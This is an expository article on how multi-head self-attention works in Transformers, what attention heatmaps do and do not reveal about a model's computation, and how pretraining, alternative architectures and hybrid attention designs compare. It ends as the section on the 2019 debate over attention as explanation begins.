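# Multi-head self-attention and what its patterns show about a model's reasoning

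## How multi-head self-attention moves information between tokens

Multi-head self-attention is the part of a Transformer that moves information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and other developers soon trained it to predict the next word of any text. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the tokens available to it and copies information from them in those proportions. "Attention" is only the technical name for this weighted averaging.

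Attention weights are easy to save and draw as a heatmap, with one row per token and darker cells for larger weights. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design, they wrote that "self-attention could yield more interpretable models", and they printed examples in which heads linked the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult". Many readers have since treated heatmaps as pictures of what a model was thinking. An attention pattern records where a head read, but it is unclear whether it also reveals what the head took from a token, why it read there, or whether the model's answer depended on it. Researchers have tested this in earnest since 2019, and understanding their experiments requires knowing how the mechanism works.

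### From text to vectors

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the unfinished sentence "Beats Music is owned by", which a good model continues with "Apple". A program called a tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. The two models in the study, GPT-2 and GPT-J, have vocabularies of about 50,000 entries. The tokenizer splits rare words into pieces, so the name Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For simplicity, this section treats the example sentence as five tokens, one per word.

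The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a table called the embedding matrix. The vectors in the original Transformer had 512 numbers, and those in large current models can have tens of thousands. Training sets the numbers in the table, along with the model's other parameters. At this stage the vector at "by" holds information only about that word.

A model that stopped here could predict only from the last token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this a zero-layer transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At best, it learns which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It can't work out "Apple" because the words that identify the company, "Beats" and "Music", are at other positions, and the model needs to move information from them to "by".

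A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so attention needs separate information about word order. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector of sine and cosine values that depend on the token's position in the text. Most current models instead use rotary embeddings. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes these as acting inside the attention step, on the query and key vectors, which the next paragraphs introduce.

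### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training, producing three shorter vectors called the query, key and value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. The original transformer, built for translation, also had layers whose queries came from the partial translation and whose keys and values came from the source sentence.

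To settle how much one token reads from another, the head takes the dot product of the reader's query and the other token's key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The head divides this score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. It then applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Every weight now lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one reader add up to 1. Finally the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds them. For all tokens at once, the whole operation is

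Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the successive tokens. The softmax part of the formula is a square table with one row per reading token and one column per token that it can read. This table is the attention pattern.

Dividing by √d_k makes the attention weights less concentrated. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_k. With 64 entries, the length they used, a typical score would be around 8 or −8. Scores of that size make the softmax put almost all the weight on one token, and its gradient, which training uses to update the model, nearly vanishes. Scaling brings typical scores back to around 1 or −1. They suspected that large scores explained an earlier finding that unscaled dot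 products did worse than a rival scoring method when d_k was large.

A model trained to predict the next token must not have access to that token. The causal mask blocks access by adding −∞ to the score of every later token before the softmax. Since e to the power −∞ is 0, later tokens receive a weight of exactly 0 and the visible tokens share all the weight. Without a mask, the softmax gives every token a positive weight. The weights must also sum to 1 even at a token for which no key matches well, so the head cannot give every token a weight near 0.

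### One head worked by hand

Suppose a head with d_k = 4 processes the first three words of the example, and the current token, "is", has the query (1, 1, 1, 1). The numbers are invented, and the value vectors have only two entries, to keep the arithmetic short. The head divides each dot product by √d_k = 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Scaled score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
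| Beats | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Music | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (4, 0) | (0.979, 0) |
| is | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.090) |

The exponentials e² ≈ 7.389, e¹ ≈ 2.718 and e⁰ = 1 total 11.107, and dividing each by this total gives the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Without the scaling, the scores 4, 2 and 0 would have given weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Summing the last column gives the head's output at "is", (0.979, 0.090).

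A heatmap of this head would be darkest at "Beats", which contributes nothing to the output. Nearly all of the output comes from "Music", which received a quarter of the weight. This happens because each weight multiplies a value vector, and the heatmap shows only the weights, not the sizes of the value vectors.

"Beats" still affects the result. Without it in the softmax, "Music" and "is" would get weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the output would be (2.924, 0.269), three times as large in the same direction. A token with a zero value can therefore shrink a head's output by taking weight from other tokens.

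One way to correct the misleading picture is to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector before drawing the pattern. For the three tokens, this gives 0, 0.979 and 0.090. Elhage and colleagues draw their patterns this way because heads sometimes attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches the query, and the value vector at such a token is small. Extreme cases are called attention sinks.

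### Several heads and one running vector

A single head produces one weighted average per token, which blurs the information it combines. Vaswani and colleagues therefore used eight heads, each with its own matrices. Each head's queries, keys and values had 64 entries, an eighth of the 512 in the full vector, so the eight heads together took about as much computation as one full-sized head. The researchers also varied the number of heads while holding computation constant, and scored English-to-German translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. One head scored 24.9, eight and sixteen heads both scored 25.8, and thirty-two scored 25.4. Several heads did better than one in this test, though by less than a point, and the lower score with thirty-two shows that heads can become too small.

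Textbook diagrams show the heads' outputs being concatenated and multiplied by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. The heads in a layer therefore work independently, each adding its own contribution to the vector at the current token without using the others' outputs.

This running vector is called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. The model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then applies a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities for the next token. In the example, the probability of "Apple" comes from the final vector at "by".

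A head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream may have thousands, so two heads can write to separate parts of it without interfering with each other. What a head writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons do this.

Attention is the first of two parts in each layer. The second is a feed-forward network, or MLP, which takes the vector at one position, expands it (from 512 entries to 2,048 in the original Transformer), applies a nonlinear function, shrinks it again and adds the result to the stream. It performs the same computation separately at every position, so no information moves from "Music" to "by" in this step. Geva and colleagues describe attention as "the only module that communicates information between positions".

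The feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, hold roughly two-thirds of each layer's parameters (Balogh, 2026, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*). The attention patterns of all the heads together therefore cover every route by which one token can affect another, but they leave out everything that happens at a token between transfers. That omitted processing can be what matters. Geva and colleagues found that when GPT-2 completes factual sentences, facts about the subject first build up at the subject's last token, mainly through the early feed-forward layers, and only then does attention carry the result to the end of the sentence.

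### Where a head reads and what it writes

Two lines of algebra separate a head into parts that researchers can study one at a time. Write x_i for the residual stream vector at token i and A_ij for the weight that token i gives to token j. Let W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O be the query, key, value and output matrices. Then

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d_k

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The query and key matrices appear only in the score, as the product W_Qᵀ W_K. The value and output matrices appear only in the output, as W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues call the first product the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads, and the second the OV circuit, which determines what it writes. The QK circuit produces the attention pattern, which contains no information about the OV circuit.

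This separation affects what a model predicts. Elhage and colleagues trained small models with a single attention layer and no feed-forward networks, and worked out how each head changed the predictions. One head helps predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to the earlier word "keep". Its OV circuit raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", whichever word it attends from. The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A heatmap of this head on "keep it in" would correctly show a strong link from "in" to "keep", but it wouldn't show that the head is raising the probability of "bay".

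If the weights A_ij stay fixed, the output of the second formula is linear in the vectors that the head reads, so doubling a token's vector doubles its contribution, and contributions from different tokens add up. The complete head is nonlinear only because the weights also depend on those vectors. In the worked example, doubling the stream vector at "Music" changes its value to (8, 0). With the old weights, the contribution from "Music" exactly doubles and the output becomes (1.958, 0.090). In the real head, however, the key also doubles, to (2, 2, 0, 0), which raises the scaled score of "Music" from 1 to 2. The weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the output is (3.746, 0.063).

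Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice on the same text, saving all the attention patterns on the first run and forcing the model to use them on the second. If we set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer reads the stream, the second run's logits in a model made only of attention layers are a linear function of the input tokens. A researcher can then break each logit into a sum of separate contributions. The method has two limits. Feed-forward networks are also nonlinear, and freezing attention patterns does not change that. The sum also explains the output only for the given patterns, not why the heads attended to those tokens.

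A less convenient consequence of linearity is that on long texts many different patterns give exactly the same output, as Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. To see why with four tokens and two-entry values, suppose the example also includes "owned", with the value (4, 1), and the head is at that position. The values of "Beats" and "owned" add up to (4, 1), and so do the values of "Music" and "is". The head could therefore lower its weights on "Music" and "is" by 0.01 each, raise its weights on "Beats" and "owned" by 0.01 each, and write exactly the same output. Weights can change in this way whenever the number of tokens exceeds the number of value dimensions by more than one. For a head with 64 dimensions, that means any text of 66 tokens or more.

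The proof concerns what an observer could infer from the output. The queries and keys still produce one definite attention pattern on any given run, but two heatmaps can look different even when the head had the same effect on the rest of the model.

### How heads build on one another

A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that earlier heads have already written to. Elhage and colleagues call this interaction composition, and they classify it by which of the later head's matrices reads the earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the earlier output changes the current token's query, and in K-composition it changes the keys that the query is compared with. Either can change which tokens the later head attends to. In V-composition, the earlier output changes the values, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head moved from other tokens.

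An example of K-composition is a model completing a repeated phrase. In a text that mentions "Beats Music" and later repeats "Beats", one head in layer 1 makes every token read the token just before it, which leaves a trace of "Beats" in the stream at "Music". In layer 2, another head's keys pick up this trace. The query at the second "Beats" matches it, so the head puts its weight on "Music" and copies that word forward as a prediction of what comes next. (Heads that complete repeated sequences like this are called induction heads.) The link from "Beats" to "Music" in the layer 2 heatmap is informative, but the heatmap doesn't show that the match depended on what the layer 1 head left at "Music". The layer 1 heatmap doesn't reveal this by itself either, since it shows only that each token reads the one before it.

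V-composition moves information along routes that no single head's heatmap shows. Suppose "owned" attends to "Music" with weight 0.5 in layer 1, and "by" attends to "owned" with weight 0.8 in layer 2. If the later head's value matrix picks up what the earlier head wrote, information from "Music" reaches "by" with a combined weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, although neither heatmap has a cell linking the two words. For whole patterns, the combined weights are the matrix product of the two heads' attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, with its own pattern and OV circuit. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting chains of three.

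The early evidence on how much these chains matter came from very small models. In a two-layer model without feed-forward networks, Elhage and colleagues found that the composition that mattered was K-composition with a head that reads the previous token. Removing all the virtual heads at once, with the attention patterns frozen, reduced the model's performance only a little. A software error had affected one of their diagrams, and the corrected version showed somewhat more composition but did not change the main finding. They guessed that virtual heads would matter more in larger models.

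This work offers a conditional answer to critics of attention as an explanation. A head's attention pattern is straightforward to interpret when the head acts alone, but the same interpretation can mislead when heads compose. For example, anyone who looked at the previous-token head's pattern without the later head's would completely misunderstand its role. The answer covers attention-only models, a narrower class than the models people use.

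### Why a late position no longer stands for one word

Attention heatmaps label their rows and columns with the tokens of the text. These labels are accurate in the first layer, where the vector at "Music" is still the embedding of "Music". After that, attention adds information from other tokens to the vector, and the feed-forward networks add their outputs. A head in layer 20 that puts weight on the position of "Music" therefore draws on this mixture, not just the original embedding.

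Brunner and colleagues measured how information from different words mixes in BERT, a 2018 Google language model that reads text in both directions and so has no causal mask. They calculated how sensitive the vector at each position was to small changes in each input word, then converted the sensitivities into percentage shares. After the first of BERT's 12 layers, the word at a given position had a median share of 30.6% in that position's vector. The median fell to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% at layer 12. In the last two layers, at about 30% of positions, another word had a larger share than the word at that position.

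The label still has some value. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the original word from the last layer's vector, and it succeeded for 93% of tokens. The map only had to choose among the words in the same passage, 58 tokens on average, which is much easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary. Both results can hold because a vector can keep a recognisable mark of its word in a few of its directions while most of its content comes from elsewhere. The mark is harder to find without a trained map. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) compared the vector at each position directly with the input embeddings and found that from about layer 8 the vectors could no longer be interpreted in terms of those embeddings.

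In models that predict the next token, the label also fades because the vector at each position has to end up encoding a different word from the one it started with. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that in such models the vectors lost information about the input token and gained information about the output token from layer to layer. Balogh's measurements on GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, are consistent with this. The embedding's part of the vector keeps a length of about 3.1 throughout, while the part the layers add grows from 6.3 in the first layers to 9.7 in the last.

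Geva and colleagues took the vector at the last token of a subject's name, late in GPT-2, and converted it into vocabulary scores as if it were the final layer's output. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of 48, the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". A heatmap would label that column "Man", but a head that attends to it has access to several facts about the character, and the attention weight alone doesn't show which of them it used.

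### Testing by intervention

Because the attention pattern leaves so much out, researchers also change a model's internal activity while it runs and observe the effect on the output. They commonly use three operations.

**Ablation** removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. If the model's answer gets worse, the component mattered. If the answer does not get worse, the component may still have been active, because another head may read the same token and do the same job.

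**Activation patching** runs a model on two inputs and copies one component's activity from one run into the other. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2022 test of this kind by a group led by Kevin Meng. The group ran a model on a prompt about the Space Needle, which the model placed in Seattle. They ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name, and the probability of "Seattle" dropped. Then they restored vectors from the clean run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. The vectors that restored it were at the subject's tokens in early feed-forward layers, and at the final token in later layers, where attention had moved the information.

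**Attention masking**, or attention knockout, blocks a single route between tokens. The researcher sets the score for a chosen pair of tokens to −∞ before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens, so that no information passes directly from one to the other in the chosen layers. *Back to the Question* (2026) uses this technique to test whether particular routes contribute to the errors that models make when irrelevant images distract them.

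In the worked head, masking and the heatmap can give different impressions of how much a token matters. Blocking "Music", which had a weight of 0.245, changes the output from (0.979, 0.090) to (0, 0.119), removing nearly all of it. Blocking "Beats", which had a weight of 0.665 but a value of zero, triples the output, because the softmax redistributes its weight to the other two tokens. An effect from masking therefore shows that the head's output depended on the pair of tokens, which may be because information moved between them or because the weights on other tokens shifted.

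Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 factual sentences each, all of which the models completed correctly. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they blocked the last token ("by") from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words before it ("is owned"), over a sliding window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and this drop came from earlier layers. The ownership relation thus seems to reach "by" before the identity of the subject does. Because each block covered every head in several adjacent layers, the results show where in the network the transfer happens but not which heads perform it.

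## Why few built-in assumptions suit pretraining on large corpora

Geva and colleagues blocked the routes along which a sentence's subject and relation reach the last token in GPT-2. The model acquired these routes, which no engineer designed, while learning to predict the next token of a large body of text. A new attention head starts with random query and key matrices, and almost nothing in its design favours one earlier token over another. Much of the Transformer's success comes from combining this lack of built-in preference with very large amounts of data, although other designs benefit from the data too.

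Pretraining means training a model on a large, general dataset before adapting it to a particular job. Text models usually learn to predict missing or upcoming words, which needs no human labelling because the text contains the answers. Transfer means reusing the resulting parameters for another task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. An inductive bias is an assumption in a model's design that makes some patterns easier to learn than others. A suitable bias reduces the amount of data a model needs, but it can also limit the model's performance once data is plentiful.

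Computer vision used this approach before language research did. Sebastian Ruder's essay *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* describes how researchers trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reused them to detect objects, estimate human poses and recognise actions in video. The method helped most in fields where examples were few and expensive to annotate.

### Three ways to connect positions

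A convolution with a window of seven tokens computes the new vector at each position as a weighted sum of that token and the three on either side, using the same seven weights at every position and for every text. This design assumes that nearby items matter most (locality) and that a pattern should have the same effect wherever it occurs (translation equivariance). Distant words can affect each other only through many layers, and twelve such layers reach 36 tokens in each direction.

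A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size vector, called its state, at each step. A word 1,000 tokens back can influence the current output only if some trace of it survives 1,000 updates. The LSTM, the standard recurrent design before the Transformer, has learned gates that control what the state keeps.

Self-attention connects any position to any other in a single layer and computes the weights from the content of the text. The same head can therefore attend to the previous word in one sentence and to a subject ten words back in the next. Because self-attention doesn't assume which positions matter, the model has to learn from examples even that neighbouring words tend to matter.

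Self-attention also takes more computation on long texts. A head computes one score for each pair of tokens, so a text of L tokens requires about L² scores, or half that with a causal mask, and doubling the text quadruples the work. With a causal mask, one head computes about 8 billion scores per layer for a text of 128,000 tokens. Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, that at such lengths this computation can take up most of the budget for running a model. Efficient implementations avoid storing the whole table of scores, but the number of multiplications still grows with the square of the length.

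A recurrent network needs only L steps to process a text of L tokens, but it must take them in order because each step depends on the state from the previous one. Within a Transformer layer, no position depends on another's output, so the hardware can compute all rows of the attention table at once. During training, the whole text is available and the causal mask hides later tokens from each position, so a 1,000-token passage gives 1,000 next-token predictions in one parallel pass. This advantage is limited to training, because a Transformer still generates new text one token at a time.

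### A test with images

Images are a clean test of inductive bias because the assumptions in a convolution suit them so well. Neighbouring pixels belong together, and a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) gave up nearly all of those assumptions. They cut each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turned each patch into a vector with the same learned matrix, and fed the sequence to a standard Transformer without a causal mask. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches, so attention covers about 38,000 pairs, compared with 2.5 billion for single pixels.

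The Vision Transformer has few built-in assumptions about images. Cutting the picture into patches assumes some locality, and the feed-forward layers treat every patch alike. But the attention layers can relate any two patches from the start, and the position embeddings initially carry no information about which patches are next to each other.

The researchers pretrained the model on three sets of labelled images, then fine-tuned each version on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each of two sizes of the model classified correctly.

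| Pretraining set | Images | Base model (86 million parameters) | Large model (307 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.91 | 76.53 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 83.97 | 85.15 |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.15 | 87.12 |

When pretrained on 1.3 million images, the large Vision Transformer did worse than the base model, and both did worse than ResNets, the standard convolutional networks. Going from 14 million to 303 million images added 0.2 points to the base model and 2.0 points to the large one, so the extra data helped mainly when the model had enough parameters to use it. On the larger datasets, the Vision Transformer overtook the ResNets.

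Dosovitskiy and colleagues summarize their results as "large scale training trumps inductive bias". To find how much data a Vision Transformer needs to outperform a ResNet, they trained both on random subsets of JFT-300M, with the same settings throughout. A Vision Transformer slightly faster than a ResNet requiring similar computation did much worse on 9 million images but better on 90 million or more. The best Vision Transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for the best ResNet with the same pretraining data, and took about a quarter of the computing time to pretrain. Differences in training schedule affect the comparison of computing time, but in a controlled comparison the Transformers needed only a quarter to half as much computation for the same accuracy.

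The trained model learned some of the image structure that its design left out. Patches close together in the image had similar position embeddings, which also showed a row-and-column structure. When the researchers supplied two-dimensional coordinates by hand, accuracy on a quick test was 64.0%, against 64.2% when the patches were numbered in a single line and 61.4% with no position information. Some heads in the lowest layers attended across most of the image, while others stayed close to their own patch, much as an early convolution does. This local behaviour was weaker in hybrid models that ran a ResNet before the Transformer. The hybrids were more accurate when little compute was used, but the advantage disappeared in the largest models.

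People or automatic systems had labelled all the images in these experiments, so the results concern the amount of data rather than learning without labels. When the researchers hid patches of images and trained the base model to predict the patches' average colour, it reached 79.9% accuracy, 2 points better than training from scratch but 4 points behind pretraining with labels. Pretraining without labels had already worked for text.

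### What GPT and BERT carried over

Unlabelled text is abundant, but labelled examples for any one task are scarce. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018) therefore trained a Transformer, the first of OpenAI's GPT series, to predict the next word, then fine-tuned it separately for each task. Fine-tuning adjusted all the pretrained parameters and added very few new ones.

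In Radford and colleagues' ablations, removing pretraining lowered the average score across tasks by 14.8 points. Keeping pretraining but replacing the Transformer with an LSTM lowered it by 5.6 points. By this measure, the architecture mattered less than half as much as pretraining.

A few months later Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, removed the causal mask, which ruled out training by next-word prediction. They instead picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them from the rest. Because the mask symbol never appears in real tasks, they used it to replace only 80% of the chosen tokens, replacing another 10% with random tokens and leaving the last 10% unchanged. They also trained the model to predict whether one passage really followed another. The training text was 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia.

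To transfer BERT to a classification task, Devlin and colleagues kept every pretrained parameter, added one output layer on top of the first token's vector, and fine-tuned everything. For a task with three possible answers, the large version of BERT needed 3,072 new weights beside its 340 million pretrained parameters. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's processors. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the large version scored 80.5, against 72.8 for GPT. The gain was large where labels were scarcest. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with 2,500 training examples, BERT reached 70.1%, against 56.0% for GPT and 61.7% for the best earlier system.

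The smaller version of BERT had nearly the same architecture as GPT apart from the attention mask, and it averaged 79.6 on the GLUE tasks against GPT's 75.1. The mask can't account for all of the difference, because GPT was pretrained only on the books in BERT's corpus, about a quarter of the text, and the pretraining tasks also differed.

Self-attention can link any two words in its input, which helped with tasks that compare two texts, such as a question and a passage. Earlier systems encoded each text separately and then compared them with a special component. BERT takes both texts as one sequence, so its ordinary self-attention layers link every word of one to every word of the other. The same layers work for tasks with one text or two, and some of their heads came to track grammatical relations.

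### Pretraining without attention

By 2021 nearly every large pretrained language model was a Transformer, which made it hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) replaced self-attention with convolutions in a model of about 230 million parameters. They pretrained it and a matching Transformer in the same way on the same web text. On movie-review sentiment, pretraining raised the Transformer's accuracy from 78.4% to 92.1% and the simplest convolutional model's from 81.7% to 92.2%. The best convolutional model was ahead on six of seven classification tasks, though usually by less than a point. On question classification, its 0.6-point lead amounted to three questions in a test set of 500.

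Those models still used some attention, because the researchers kept the attention that lets the output side of the model read the input side. The seven tasks also involved only one text at a time. On MultiNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, the convolutions reached about 75% and the Transformer about 84%. On questions about a passage, the convolutions scored about 70 and the Transformer about 90. Tay and colleagues attributed these gaps to the lack of a good way for the two texts to interact. When they tested this explanation by adding one attention layer between the texts, the convolutions' accuracy on MultiNLI rose to about 83%.

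Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining Without Attention*, did better on such pairs without restoring attention. Their model, BiGS, uses state-space layers, which update a fixed-size state from token to token as a recurrent network does. Because the update is linear, the layer is equivalent to one very long convolution and can process tokens in parallel during training. Each layer has one set of weights for processing the text forward and another for processing it backward, and neither depends on the text. The model then multiplies the forward and backward summaries entry by entry, a step called gating, so that each can amplify or suppress the other.

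| Model, about 350 million parameters | GLUE average, 11 billion tokens of pretraining | GLUE average, 29 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (attention) | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| BiGS (state-space layers with gating) | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| State-space layers without gating | 77.2 | 79.8 |
| Attention with gating | 81.8 | 82.9 |

The models' averages are identical, but their scores differ by task. With 11 billion tokens, BiGS led on both tasks that involve a single sentence and trailed, often by only a fraction of a point, on all six that compare two. Gating accounts for most of its success, but adding gating to the attention model made that model slightly worse, so BiGS did not match attention simply because the design around its weights was better. Wang and colleagues pretrained all of these models on sequences of at most 128 tokens and did not build a version that generates text. Under those conditions,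 fixed weights and enough data matched attention. The Vision Transformer's lesson about weak assumptions is therefore only part of the explanation for text, and an average score can hide the tasks on which attention makes a difference.

### Copying from the context

Exact copying is one such task. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model with a fixed-size state fails at it once the text is long enough. After such a model reads a string, its output depends only on its state, so a model whose state has four possible values can produce at most four different copies. There are eight strings of three letters from a two-letter alphabet, so it must get at least half of them wrong. In general, a model whose state has |S| possible values can correctly copy at most a fraction |S| / Dᴸ of the strings of length L over an alphabet of D tokens.

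A Transformer avoids this limit because it keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer Transformer that copies text much as induction heads do. It searches the text for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and writes whatever followed them. The network's size grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

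But real state-space models have large states. The researchers estimate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens, so the proof alone does not show that a practical model will fail. They therefore trained Transformers and Mamba, a leading state-space model, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, using about 160 million parameters for each model. The Transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than Mamba. When the researchers trained the models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero just past that length, while the Transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

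The researchers then tested whether the Transformer used lookup by planting repeated sequences in the strings, which should confuse a model that searches for its last few tokens. Accuracy held when the repeats were up to four tokens long and dropped when they were five or longer, which suggests that the lookup uses about five tokens.

The gap also appears in models pretrained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a 410-million-parameter Transformer beat a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model. The Mamba models generally predicted their training text slightly better than Transformers of the same size, so the usual measure of pretraining quality did not reveal the weakness.

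State-space models do better than Transformers when a task needs only a small running summary. In one variant of the lookup test, the researchers gave the search key before the text instead of after it, so a model could look for the key and ignore everything else. Mamba then handled long inputs perfectly and outperformed two of the Transformer variants. An earlier study found that LSTMs also track a simple changing variable over long sequences better than Transformers do.

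### Full, sparse and linear attention in 2026

Developers now choose among several ways to compute attention. Full attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, while sparse attention skips most pairs. With a sliding window of 128 tokens, a text of 128,000 tokens needs about 16 million scores per head instead of 8 billion. Some sparse designs also add a few tokens that every token can attend to.

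Linear attention leaves out the softmax, and a little algebra shows why this removes the quadratic cost. Let k, v and q be the key, value and query at each token. The head keeps a square table S, adds the product of key and value at every token, and multiplies the table by the current query to get its output:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

output_t = S_tᵀ q_t = Σ_{i≤t} (k_i · q_t) v_i

The sum on the right is ordinary attention with the raw dot product in place of the softmax weight. The head needs only the table S, so it never has to revisit earlier tokens. With 64 dimensions, the table has 4,096 entries at any sequence length, whereas a full-attention head stores about 16 million numbers at 128,000 tokens. However, the fixed-size state again makes exact recall difficult. Entries with similar keys also interfere with each other, so a newer version, Gated DeltaNet, partly erases the existing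 value for a key before writing a new one and lets old entries fade.

Some openly released models are hybrids that mix types of attention. In *HydraHead*, a study from Alibaba, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that MiniMax-M1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 alternate linear-attention layers with full ones, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash mixes full and sliding-window attention. Some developers have turned away from linear attention. MiniMax used a hybrid design for M1 in 2025 but not for its M2 series. Tan and colleagues group M2 with GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as projects that settled on full or sparse attention, and they report that models combining linear and full attention have proved difficult to train.

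HydraHead mixes attention types among the heads of each layer and uses interventions to decide which heads keep full attention. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B, a Transformer with 448 heads, pairs of long prompts that were identical except for the answer hidden in them, such as a number. They applied activation patching to one head at a time, holding the outputs of later attention layers fixed so that those layers could not compensate. A head's score is the share of the model's preference for the correct answer that the patch removes. A second round traced the earlier heads that feed the important ones. The researchers chose interventions over inspecting attention patterns because a head may attend strongly to the right token and have its effect cancelled later in the model, or attend diffusely and still supply the information that determines the answer.

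Only 29 heads, 6.5% of the total, passed the threshold for being critical to retrieval, and 407 had almost no effect. Ten layers contained both kinds, so assigning one type of attention to a whole layer either gives full attention to heads that don't need it or discards heads the model needs. As a check, the researchers disabled heads in order of their scores. Disabling the top 1% or so destroyed most of the model's ability to find the hidden answer, while disabling the same number at random had little effect.

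The hybrid keeps full attention in the 112 highest-ranked heads, a quarter of the total, and converts the other 336 to Gated DeltaNet. The table compares this choice with two simpler ones at the same ratio. The scores are percentages, and the retrieval columns are for tasks with a single hidden item to find.

| Choice of full-attention heads | Retrieval, 16,000–32,000 tokens | Retrieval, 64,000–256,000 tokens | Hard reasoning tests |
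|---|---|---|---|
| Same share in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 28.7 |
| Random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| Causal ranking across the model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |

After further training on a total of 15 billion tokens, HydraHead found single items in texts of 256,000 tokens 94.5% of the time. The original Qwen model, built for 32,000 tokens, scored zero at 256,000 tokens, and a version with stretched position encodings scored 40.2%. The conversion reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 69.5% to 52.8%. The researchers picked the heads using the same kinds of retrieval task they later used for testing, although at much shorter lengths, so the retrieval scores favour their method more than the reasoning scores do. Linear-attention heads don't compute a table of softmax weights, so only a quarter of HydraHead's heads have an attention pattern to draw.

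## The 2019 dispute over swapped attention weights

HydraHead's researchers ranked heads by importance using interventions rather than attention patterns. Before 2019, however, language researchers commonly highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reasons for a model's output. In 2016 Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky wrote that "attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", which Jain and Wallace (2019) quote as the common view in *Attention is not Explanation*.

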